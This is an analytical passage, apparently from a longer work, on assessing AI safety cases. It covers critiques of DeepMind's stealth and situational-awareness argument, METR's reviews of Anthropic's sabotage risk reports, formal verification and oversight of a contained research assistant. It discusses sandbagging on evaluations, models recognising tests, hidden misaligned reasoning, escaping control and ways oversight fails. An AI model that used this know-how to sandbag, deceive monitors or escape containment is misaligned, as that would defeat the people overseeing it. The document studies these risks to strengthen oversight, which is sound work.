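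The reviewers developed four routes to harm in detail. In two of them, a model already in use weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model may do this deliberately, or staff may rely on it so much that they no longer understand their own systems. In the third, a misaligned model causes the harm directly. In the fourth, an employee creates the danger by mistake, for example by giving a model far more access than its task requires.

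The fourth route is the most damaging to DeepMind's first premise. In one of the team's scenarios, an engineer lets a coding agent work on systems close to those that serve customers. The agent changes some settings, making a failure more likely. Its summary of the change is plausible, the automated tests pass, and a colleague approves. Ordinary traffic then sets off a chain of failures that cuts off payment processors, airlines and hospitals.

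The agent needed only the ability to write code. It hid nothing, and it could have done the same without knowing it was an AI model. In this scenario and two others like it, the reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary. They consider all three scenarios moderately plausible without further safeguards. That is their judgement, but the premise is about what could happen, so a credible scenario is enough to put it in doubt.

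### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The reviewers also looked for real events that contradicted the comparison with employees. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate that this cost the British economy alone up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

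DeepMind's comparison depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In both cases, however, such people did great damage with a single change. They did not need to deceive anyone, because they had access to a powerful system and the usual controls failed. A misaligned model with the same access might therefore need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for its claim about people, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph containing neither.

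Accidents are an imperfect analogy for sabotage. Companies release many updates and very few cause a disaster, so a model trying to cause one would have to identify which change would do it, which could require some situational awareness. But a saboteur can search for the most damaging change, which an engineer would make only by bad luck.

Whether the two cases count as counter-examples also depends on what "severe harm" means. The safety case does not define it, so the reviewers chose a threshold of $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's outage meets this threshold, but Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. Another DeepMind paper, from 2025, describes severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and even the CrowdStrike outage might not fit that description. DeepMind could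 therefore reply that neither case is a counter-example, but it would first have to specify a threshold and then show that oversight has reliably prevented harms above it.

In an appendix, the reviewers also mention Société Générale, a French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised positions from his supervisors. This is closer to scheming, and the loss is well above their threshold. However, the trader concealed a good deal, and it is unclear whether he had "top human-level stealth" because DeepMind never defined the term.

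### Would it help to show that both abilities are absent?

DeepMind argued only that the model lacks at least one of two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers advise developers to show that a model lacks both. A model with stealth but no situational awareness could still do harm if its instructions happened to contain the information it needed. A model with situational awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly with their support.

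If the model lacks both abilities, the argument can use a weaker first premise, that every route to severe harm needs at least one of them. The table shows which routes each version would rule out.

| What the route needs | Model lacks one ability | Model lacks both |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities | Blocked | Blocked |
| Only stealth | Blocked only if stealth is the missing one | Blocked |
| Only situational awareness | Blocked only if awareness is the missing one | Blocked |
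| Neither | Open | Open |

So the advice helps with the two middle rows but makes the second premise harder to support. Suppose the tests give 90% confidence that the model lacks stealth and 90% that it lacks situational awareness, and the results are independent. We can then be 99% confident that it lacks at least one of these abilities, but only 81% confident that it lacks both. In practice the results are not independent, because DeepMind tested both abilities in much the same way and one flaw could spoil both sets of results.

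The advice does not address the last row, which includes the coding agent that changed the settings. More evidence that the model lacks stealth or awareness would not make that accident less likely. The developer would have to either narrow the claim to harm from scheming or add separate arguments about the other routes. The reviewers recommend doing one or the other elsewhere in their paper, and that deals with the missing routes better than their advice about the two abilities does.

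The table also assumes that if a model lacks an ability in testing, the system in use will lack it too, which may be false. Instructions, stored memories and tools can supply information that the model did not have during a test. Software that links many small actions can hide a harmful plan from monitors that look at each action separately.

### What the evidence supported

DeepMind's top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This is broader than the argument for it, since most of the paper is about severe harm from scheming. The abstract also uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

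The claim applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use only within Google DeepMind or use by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The second reading would include people who work on Android, Chrome and Google's cloud services, where a mistake could affect billions of users.

The reviewers weighed the evidence in words instead of numbers, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. For both abilities, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the ability in real use.

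Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on the same step, noticing that a task could not be finished without changing a configuration file. A model could fail at this step because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, so nine such failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks situational awareness than failures at nine different steps would be. Most of these tests also ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over many sessions. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and the reviewers counted two others as weak evidence against it.

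The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them look at it from new angles, but that the ratings were not directly useful. Predictably, DeepMind's tests gave more support to a claim about the tests themselves than to a claim about the world.

### The three counter-cases

The reviewers used their counter-cases to argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that the model would cause severe harm.

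In the first, the reviewers argue that the tests cannot support the conclusion DeepMind draws from them. A model might be sandbagging, that is, deliberately doing badly, and if it did so unnoticed, it would be showing the stealth that the tests had failed to find. The reviewers object that DeepMind offered no proof that this had not happened. Proof is too much to ask, but DeepMind could have gathered some evidence, for example by training the model on the tests and checking whether it still failed, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. The reviewers add that safety engineers typically want failure rates of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can establish such a rate from test behavior alone.

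The second counter-case concerns oversight. DeepMind gave few details about who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could switch the model off. Models work faster than employees and can produce more than people have time to read. Many copies of a model can also make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired, ignore alarms after too many false ones and trust a system that has usually been right. Monitoring also stops being independent if models help write the software that monitors other models.

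In the third, the reviewers argue that even good tests of the product are not enough. A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next, so somebody has to control and record changes. The testing software needs checking too, and the company needs people with the authority to stop a profitable release. Aviation and nuclear power require evidence about the organisation as well as the product, but DeepMind's case contained almost no evidence about the organisation.

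### The case for DeepMind

DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. Three of these ten describe ways a model might do harm with less stealth than the first premise requires: it might act too fast for its overseers, have more opportunities than any employee, or write code too sophisticated for people to follow. DeepMind still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but it did not say how large these risks were or why it accepted them, both of which Assurance 2.0 would require.

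It is also unclear whether anyone used the safety case to make a decision. DeepMind cited it in the published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's properties and test results, which suggests it may have influenced the release. But in September 2025 the company described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not settle the question and judged the safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy.

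If DeepMind wrote the paper as research, many of the reviewers' complaints are too harsh. A research paper doesn't need a hazard log or a named person with the power to halt a release. The objection to the first premise still applies, because a route to harm that needs neither ability is a counter-example whatever the paper's purpose.

The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and worry that criticism may discourage other companies from doing the same. Outsiders can't review a safety case that a developer keeps private, so a developer that publishes a flawed one has done more for safety than the criticism suggests.

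### Splitting the claim by route

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp builds robots to work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the software. Engineers often rely on a supplier's safety case for a component, so the team asked whether RobotCorp could rely on DeepMind's.

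RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's safety case for its own use of the model. The case covered only use inside Google, and many of the defeaters (possible reasons the argument might fail) were still unresolved. The reviewers also set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, while RobotCorp would not accept losses above $10 million. Barrett and colleagues add that DeepMind's argument relied on Google's oversight, so it was not really about the model's inability to cause harm. A customer who buys the model would not get that oversight.

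The reviewers expect that even genuine inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and awareness of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

For RobotCorp, they wrote a new top-level claim, that the agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. They divided it by the kind of route:

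| Source of harm | Largest acceptable chance | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | In a separate safety case |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | In a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | In RobotCorp's safety case |

The three chances add up to one in 10,000. This works only if every harmful event belongs to exactly one row, so the team assigned each event with several causes to its main cause. They had not yet tested this rule on difficult cases. They further divided scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm from the agent's actions on RobotCorp's own systems. They gave the full one in 40,000 to the software branch, which leaves nothing for the other branch. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to set these figures.

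The new case no longer depends on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. Barrett and colleagues list that premise as a defeater and plan to delete the branch that contains it. Splitting the claim by route and adding controls has only partly fixed the problem, though they consider it fixed. Some of the new controls, such as physical limits on how a robot can move, would also work against mistakes. But most routes that need neither stealth nor awareness belong in the row for mistakes, and that row refers to a safety case the team did not write.

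The new design settled several doubts about oversight by no longer assuming that a human reviewer can outsmart the agent. It sends every change through automated checks that the agent cannot alter, and examines changes both individually and together.

However, 17 of the 18 defeaters in their main table remain at least partly unresolved. Eleven of these concern the branch they intend to delete. The other six include the possibility that the agent acts before anyone can respond, that several controls fail for the same reason, and that working with the agent changes employees' behaviour unpredictably. They also haven't explained where the figure of one in 10,000 comes from.

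The team compared the new list of routes with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisations and found that it still had gaps. They had not considered that the agent might influence staff, teach a malicious employee new skills, or help an outside attacker get into RobotCorp's systems. In the end, they changed RobotCorp's decision to whether to pay for more work on the controls. RobotCorp would decide whether to use the agent only after it had evidence that the controls worked.

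### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models, has reviewed similar documents with much more help from the developer. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the report's full text and internal evidence, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

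Anthropic considered nine routes to harm, including sabotaging safety research, escaping the company's control and influencing decisions in major governments. It argued that each contributed little risk and concluded that the overall risk was low. This inference depends on the list including every important route. METR agreed with the inference and rated both the reasoning and the information behind it as sufficient.

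METR objected to other parts of the argument. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR wanted to know how complex the tasks had to be, and suggested stating the limit as the length of a task. It also thought the model might be able to reason about simple misaligned goals without writing anything down. It asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what would change the conclusion, and to summarise some of the information removed from the public version.

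Anthropic made several changes in response. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. DeepMind's reviewers had no similar chance to get answers or corrections as they worked.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. The model might have behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It asked for deeper investigation of the model's awareness of tests and its ability to disguise misaligned reasoning.

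METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against routes to harm that would cause frequent accidents. They provide little evidence about whether a model is waiting for a better opportunity, just as the Nimrod's 30 years in the air provided little evidence about the risk of a rare leak near a hot duct.

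Later that spring, METR did find a missing route in a separate argument Anthropic had published about the risks of automating AI research and development. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objects that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up this research before automating all of it. A developer that watched only for full automation could miss the danger while people were still doing part of the work.

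## Can an argument cover routes that nobody has listed?

A safety case can rule out routes to harm that nobody has thought of if its premises are about something all routes share, just as a bar's ban on under-18s applies to teenagers the doorman has never met. One way is to divide routes into groups that together cover every possibility. Another is to find something that every route needs and show that it is absent. A third is to prove mathematically that the system never enters a harmful state. All three methods rely on an assumption instead of a list of routes.

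### Dividing the possibilities so that nothing is left out

Every route to harm either has a given property A or lacks it, whatever A may be. An argument can start from this:

1. Every route to harm either has A or lacks A.
2. Something blocks every route that has A.
3. Something blocks every route that lacks A.
4. Therefore, something blocks every route to harm.

The first premise is a truth of logic and needs no evidence. The engineer could say that anyone hurt on the footbridge will be hurt either because the deck or the railings gave way, or while both held. The crush at the stairs falls into the second group, though she hasn't thought of it. But she doesn't know what to test for that group, because "nobody gets hurt while the deck and railings hold" is nearly as broad as the claim that the bridge is safe.

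Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) divide cyberattacks in this way in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, their template for an inability argument about cyber risk. Every attack is either conventional or novel, which they note is logically true. For conventional attacks, the developer can draw on past experience to list combinations of attacker, method and target, such as a person without technical training who looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer can then test whether the model would help. Novel attacks may be impossible to foresee, so the developer relies on detecting them after release and responding, as in Barrett and colleagues' seven-day fragment.

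The claim about novel attacks has therefore changed from "the model can't do this" to "we will notice in time". Goemans and colleagues leave open the problems that the developer has an incentive not to shut a model down and that harm may come faster than anybody can respond. A developer that has let people download the model can't withdraw it at all. Separating known attacks from novel ones is still worthwhile, because authors who listed only known attacks could have said nothing about novel ones.

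The logic works only if every attack belongs to exactly one of the two groups. Goemans and colleagues describe conventional attacks as reasonably well understood and novel ones as unlike any known attack. A familiar kind of fraud on an unheard-of scale fits neither description well, so the people responsible for each group might leave it to those responsible for the other. The developer can prevent this by writing down which attacks count as conventional and treating all others as novel.

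Other divisions in the template are not true by logic, though they look similar. A test may understate a model's ability because the evaluators did too little to bring it out, or because the model deliberately did badly. The template includes the assumption that these are all the key causes, but gives no evidence for it. Yet Goemans and colleagues mention a model that fails to learn from poor examples of a task but could succeed with a strategy the evaluators hadn't thought of. This could happen even if the evaluators worked hard and the model did its best. A reviewer should therefore check whether each division in a safety case is true by logic or is only a short list of possibilities.

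### Finding something that every route needs

An argument from a necessary condition has this form:

1. Every route to harm needs R.
2. R is absent.
3. Therefore, no route to harm is open.

R can be a resource, a kind of access or an ability. For example, bringing a litre of tap water to the boil takes more than 300 kilojoules, and a small household battery stores roughly 10. No circuit can boil the water using only that battery's energy, so nobody has to examine the circuits one by one. But somebody could use the battery to light a gas ring. The energy figures are correct, but the argument wrongly assumed that all the heat had to come from the battery. Similarly, some of Layzell's evolved circuits picked up a steady signal from nearby computers instead of generating one.

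The doubt is now about whether every route to harm requires R. A single route that does not require R would refute that claim, and it may be one that nobody has thought of. DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness was a claim of this kind.

Some claims of necessity are much better supported than others. It is true by definition that nobody can fall off the footbridge without being on it. The battery argument relies on the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested since the nineteenth century. A record of past accidents is weaker support. Suppose that all 50 recorded accidents on similar bridges happened when more than 100 people were on them. Even if 6% of accidents on these bridges happened with fewer people, 50 in a row without an exception would still occur about one time in 22. The rarity of exceptions in the past also offers little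 protection against a system that can search for them.

Removing the conditions that are most certainly necessary for harm often sacrifices the most usefulness. The town can prevent every fall from the bridge by closing it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar rule, that an AI system should have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. The paper classes this among "conservative" rules, which aim to be enough for safety without being necessary for it. The rule would exclude most of what people want AI for. Developers are therefore tempted to choose a condition that a useful system can do without, and to be less strict about whether harm requires it.

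Goemans and colleagues use a level of skill as the condition. They advise developers to test at least the "easiest" attacks, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. They think a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. They are in effect assuming that every harmful attack needs at least as much skill as the easiest one on the list. They caution that governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know which is easiest, and they suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. Another problem is that "easy" usually means easy for people, and a model may fail at something a beginner can do yet succeed at something that takes an expert a week.

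### Proving that a system never enters a bad state

Suppose the town fits turnstiles at both ends of the footbridge and connects them to a counter. The counter starts at zero, adds one when somebody enters and subtracts one when somebody leaves. The turnstiles let people in only while the count, n, is below 200. The engineer can prove that n never exceeds 200:

1. At the start n is 0, which is no more than 200.
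2. If somebody enters, n was at most 199, so it is now at most 200.
3. If somebody leaves, n gets smaller.
4. Therefore, n is at most 200 after any number of entries and exits.

This is a proof by induction. It covers every possible order of arrivals and departures, including ones she never imagined, such as the busload at dusk. Mathematicians use the word "invariant" for a property that every step preserves.

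*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) applies the idea to a car's automatic emergency brake. Let S be a set of states known to be safe, and let EB(S) be the states that braking can lead to from S. Engineers must show that EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any state in S leads to a state in S. But somebody must first decide which states belong in S. Rueß and Burton note that a car drives in an open environment, where some conditions are unknown in advance and nobody can specify the right behaviour for every condition.

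The engineer's proof is about a number in a counter. If a father carried his daughter through on his shoulders, or a boy climbed the fence, there would be more people on the bridge than the counter showed, but the proof would still be correct. These are gaps between the model and the bridge. The specification may also be wrong, since 200 people are enough for a crush if they all stand at the stairs. Finally, the counter can fail. If it loses power and restarts at zero with 150 people on the bridge, another 200 can get in.

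A proof about a safety case has the same limits. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* describes software that translates a safety case into logical rules and checks whether the top-level claim follows. The paper's opening example is an argument meant to convince a father that a student is a safe driver for his son. The argument doesn't mention the condition of the student's car. A computer can check every inference from the claims provided, but it can't detect that a claim about the car is missing unless a person or another program supplies a further rule.

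### Sixteen bugs in verified programs

In formal verification, programmers prove that a program meets a specification, and software checks every step of the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three programs verified this way: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Such protocols are hard to program correctly.

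They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash in between destroyed data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the program to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool approved any program at all if the software checking the proof had crashed |

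None of the bugs was in the protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking for one there. To show the gap in IronFleet's specification, they changed seven lines so that the program no longer discarded duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about this and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the requirement differently. The faulty tool was also IronFleet's. Its proof checker kept crashing because it was packaged with incompatible libraries, and the tool parsed the output incorrectly and reported success.

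One of the eleven bugs came from code that Verdi's developers had generated from verified code. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another crashed because it ran out of a type of memory while listing the missed requests. The proof covered what the program computes but not how much memory it needs.

These results suggest that the proofs were effective. Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs reported within a year in four unverified programs that companies use. They warn against comparing totals, because those programs are much larger and have many more users. But they explain the difference well. A verified part can violate a proven property only if its programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools hides it, whereas one mistake is enough in the unverified code around it. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts, and the researchers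 found no bugs in the code connecting it to the network and disk.

The bugs were also concentrated in the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools, which usually came to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues built software to test these parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of its tests give the verification tools a program they should reject, to see whether they do.

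The study covered only three research prototypes, and nobody knows how many bugs it missed. Because the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, they may have overlooked bugs in the operating system or hardware. An earlier study that they cite tested compilers, which translate programs into machine code, and found 11 bugs in a verified one. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* similarly concludes that programs using the same protocol as Verdi are only as reliable as their programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in saying this, but Fonseca and colleagues' findings support it.

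### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such proofs to AI systems and their effects on the world. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, if the world model is right. The verifier can check the outputs themselves, so nobody needs to understand how the AI system produces them.

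They argue that tests alone can't provide such a guarantee, citing the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding has since reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a strong argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because engineers achieved that rate with approximate models and safety margins. The designers of London's Millennium Bridge still missed the effect of people's footsteps.

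The definition of guaranteed safe AI includes the completeness premise almost word for word, since the world model should cover "all potential future effects" that matter to the specification. The programme therefore depends on whether anyone can build such a model.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the model matches reality. He maintains a popular software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a similar objection using the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars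 mission failing, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

Dickson also thinks that proving a given DNA sequence harmless to people would require simulating whole human bodies, with some 36 trillion cells each, for years. In 2022, a leading research group managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Dickson describes the programme as seeking a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can allow for some probability of harm. Another reader comments on Dickson's post that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much more modest proofs, such as a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. That is far easier to prove, but somebody has to list the pathogens, and the machine might still make one that isn't on the list.

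### Can the model of the world be good enough?

In one of their three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The system then meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%, but an ε of one in a thousand gives only 37%. The guarantee depends on ε, which has to include the chance that the model omits something nobody has thought of. This replaces the completeness premise with a probability that is as hard to estimate as the engineer's 5% chance that her list was incomplete.

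They also reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world predictable enough for that should be predictable enough to model well. It's not clear that this follows. A dangerous system needs accurate predictions only about the plan it chooses, and it can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas the verifier needs a model that is accurate about every plan the system might choose. People may also have to build that model before anyone has a system that understands the world so well.

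Their last and best reply is that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. With this reply they accept Hatfield-Dodds's point that the problem has moved, but outsiders can now read the assumptions and dispute them. His preferred alternative is also compatible with their approach, since asking what could go wrong is a good way to find out what a world model lacks.

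People are especially difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours, rather than a prediction of what a person will do, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Researchers call the set an over-approximation if it contains everything that people might really do, and usually more. The footbridge engineer could assume that each person on the bridge may walk, run, stop or turn round at any moment. If she also allows for people climbing over the railings, she can no longer prove that nobody will fall. Enlarging the set makes it more likely to be complete but reduces what anyone can prove.

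A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology when an advanced AI system might be able to manipulate people. If the model allows a reader to do anything after reading a message, the verifier could approve almost no messages.

The developer can also watch for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a backup system when they appear. Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model is right, so its users need evidence about the model. Monitoring helps only if the error shows up before it causes harm, and the backup needs its own safety argument, since a self-driving car, for example, can't simply switch off its controls on a motorway.

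Proofs about AI systems would also take an enormous amount of work, and Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI will do much of it. They expect no significant safety concerns from an AI system that is trained only on mathematics and computer science and can act only by adding to a library of formal facts. They argue that such a system would know little about the outside world and have no means of influencing it. This is an informal argument from a necessary condition, so the plan for obtaining proofs relies partly on an unproved claim that this system would be safe.

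### Developments in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research area but notes that formally reliable world models "remain challenging to construct". Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the difficulty of specifying correct behaviour is fundamental. One of his results is that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But computers often solve individual cases easily, so this result doesn't rule out useful proofs about particular systems.

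The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, has changed its plans. ARIA originally wanted to combine scientific world models with proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks from other AI systems. It hoped for guarantees like those expected in nuclear power and passenger aviation. Some researchers listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* were to develop mathematical languages for describing and over-approximating many parts of the world.

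In the revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, ARIA says that its thinking has evolved and mentions the pace of AI progress. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now aims to build tools that let AI agents produce formally verified products quickly and in large numbers. It is also funding eight projects to test whether this makes strong cyber defence practical.

This goal is more achievable because people design software to follow exact rules, so they can model it far more accurately than a crowd or a human cell. Verified software could also make it harder for an AI system to break into other computers. But a proof that a computer system resists certain attacks still depends on the kinds of parts in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs, and it is much narrower than a proof that an AI system will do no harm.

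### Where the completeness premise has gone

All three forms of argument still need something in place of the premise that the list of routes is complete:

| Form of argument | What replaces the completeness premise | Evidence that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Division into A and everything else | The claim that something blocks "everything else" | Drills that measure how quickly staff detect and stop an unfamiliar attack |
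| Necessary condition | The claim that every route needs the condition | Laws of nature, past incidents, and attempts by experts to find a route without it |
| Proof | The claim that the model, specification and trusted parts match the real system | Tests of the unverified parts, faulty programs that the tools should reject, and records of wrong predictions |

The forms work better together. A developer can't list novel cyberattacks, but might argue that every attack carried out by the model itself needs a network connection. It could then try to prove that the software around the model never opens one. With that proof, reviewers could concentrate on whether every such attack needs a connection and whether the hardware behaves as the proof assumes.

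Critics can often test a claim of necessity before anyone uses the system, by looking for a counter-example on paper. They can also test a proof's assumptions early, by trying to break the parts it relies on. A promise to detect novel attacks in time is harder to check in advance. Drills can expose slow staff or a faulty shutdown procedure, but whoever designs a drill has to think of the attack first.

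## How should a proposal for containment or oversight be examined?

Containment means limits on what an AI system can reach or affect. Oversight means people or other systems watching what it does and able to step in. Developers often propose both in a single sentence, such as "the model runs on an isolated network and our staff read everything it writes". This sounds reassuring, but it is too vague to check. A reviewer can make it checkable in five steps:

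1. State the harm, the system, the setting and the period.
2. Write the claim as "there is no route to this harm, within these limits".
3. Write out every premise that the claim needs.
4. Ask of each premise what would make it false, who has looked, and how anybody would notice if it failed.
5. Record the doubts that remain and what would void the case.

The reviewer asks what has to be true for the proposal to work, and can put most of these questions to the people who run the facility. This doesn't require knowing how to break into a computer network.

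### An assistant in the basement

Suppose an institute that develops batteries wants an AI research assistant to analyse measurements and suggest experiments. The assistant would run on an isolated network. Staff would carry measurements in on a disk and bring reports out, and a scientist would read each report before anybody acted on it. The director concludes that the assistant is safe.

The first step is to ask what she means. After some discussion, the institute settles on two harms: an injury to anybody, or a loss of more than $100,000 to somebody outside the institute. Theft of the institute's own data is not included, and because the harms are now in writing, somebody can object to the omission. The system is one version of the assistant, with its tools and stored notes. The setting is this network, these 12 scientists and work on batteries. Saying only that the system will be deployed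 would have been too vague because, as Buhl and colleagues note, there are many types and degrees of deployment. The period is January to June, so somebody will have to look again in July, when the network and the staff will have changed.

The claim is then that, from January to June, this version of the assistant, on this network and with these readers, has no route to causing an outsider an injury or a loss of more than $100,000. A single open route would refute this claim, so a reviewer knows what to look for. The director might prefer to write that the institute has taken strong precautions, but that weaker claim would still be true after a disaster.

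The argument for it runs:

1. The assistant can cause the harm only over a connection out of the network or through a report that somebody acts on.
2. No connection out of the network is open to the assistant.
3. Staff stop every report that would lead to the harm if somebody acted on it.
4. Therefore, there is no route by which the assistant causes the harm.

The argument is valid. Its first premise is a claim about what every route to harm needs, so the reviewer looks for a route that needs neither a connection nor a report. She walks round the basement and finds an oven. The institute had put it on the isolated network so that the assistant could read its temperature, but the assistant can switch it on through the same cable. Somebody could get burned even if nothing leaves the network and nobody acts on a report. The institute can replace the cable with a thermometer that only sends readings,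 and the reviewer should then check what else is connected to the network.

### Premises about the boundary

The second premise, that no connection is open, is too broad to check. The institute's design closes every connection on a list except the disk, which staff handle under supervision. So the premise is true only if the list is complete, the services the network shares with other systems are inside the boundary, and the equipment in the basement matches the design. The table applies the three questions to each of these conditions.

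| Premise | What would make it false? | Who has looked? | How would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connections are known | Somebody added a link during a repair and never recorded it | The technician who wrote the list | They wouldn't, because the alarms cover only the listed connections |
| Shared services are inside the boundary | The server that checks passwords in the basement also serves the offices upstairs | Nobody | From the server's records, if anybody read them |
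| The set-up matches the design | An update changed a setting | The supplier, on the day of installation | From a test after every change, in which an engineer checks that nothing outside answers |

The answers in the second column are ordinary, and most describe somebody doing their job, but the other two columns should worry the director. The technician is the worst person to check his own list, for the same reason the mechanics overlooked missing branches in the fault tree. Nobody has checked the password server because nobody thinks of it as a connection. It appears in the office drawing, which a different team maintains.

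Experience can't support a premise if nobody would notice it failing. The first three months would look the same whether or not an unrecorded link existed. The reviewer should therefore examine the top row most closely, because the institute has no way of finding out that it is wrong there. She could ask someone other than the technician to trace every cable from the equipment, without looking at the list.

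She could also ask who has red-teamed the shared services. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend red-teaming every service a model could access during training, including those that only store copies of web pages.

### Premises about the readers

Reading reports is a form of oversight that works only if readers see what matters, understand it, have time for it and can act on what they find.

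The readers see only what the assistant wrote, which may leave out what matters. If it recommends a new electrolyte, for example, the danger might lie in a measurement it didn't report. The institute can give the readers the measurements and a full record of the assistant's work, but this makes the next two premises harder to satisfy. Only two of the 12 scientists are chemists, so the other ten can check whether a report on electrolytes is tidy but can't judge whether it is correct.

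Time is the easiest of the four to check. If the assistant writes 40 reports a day and a careful reading takes half an hour, reading them all takes 20 hours. Two readers with three hours each can read 12 reports carefully, so the other 28 will get a glance. The institute can limit the assistant to 12 reports a day or give up the third premise, since staff won't really be reading most of the reports.

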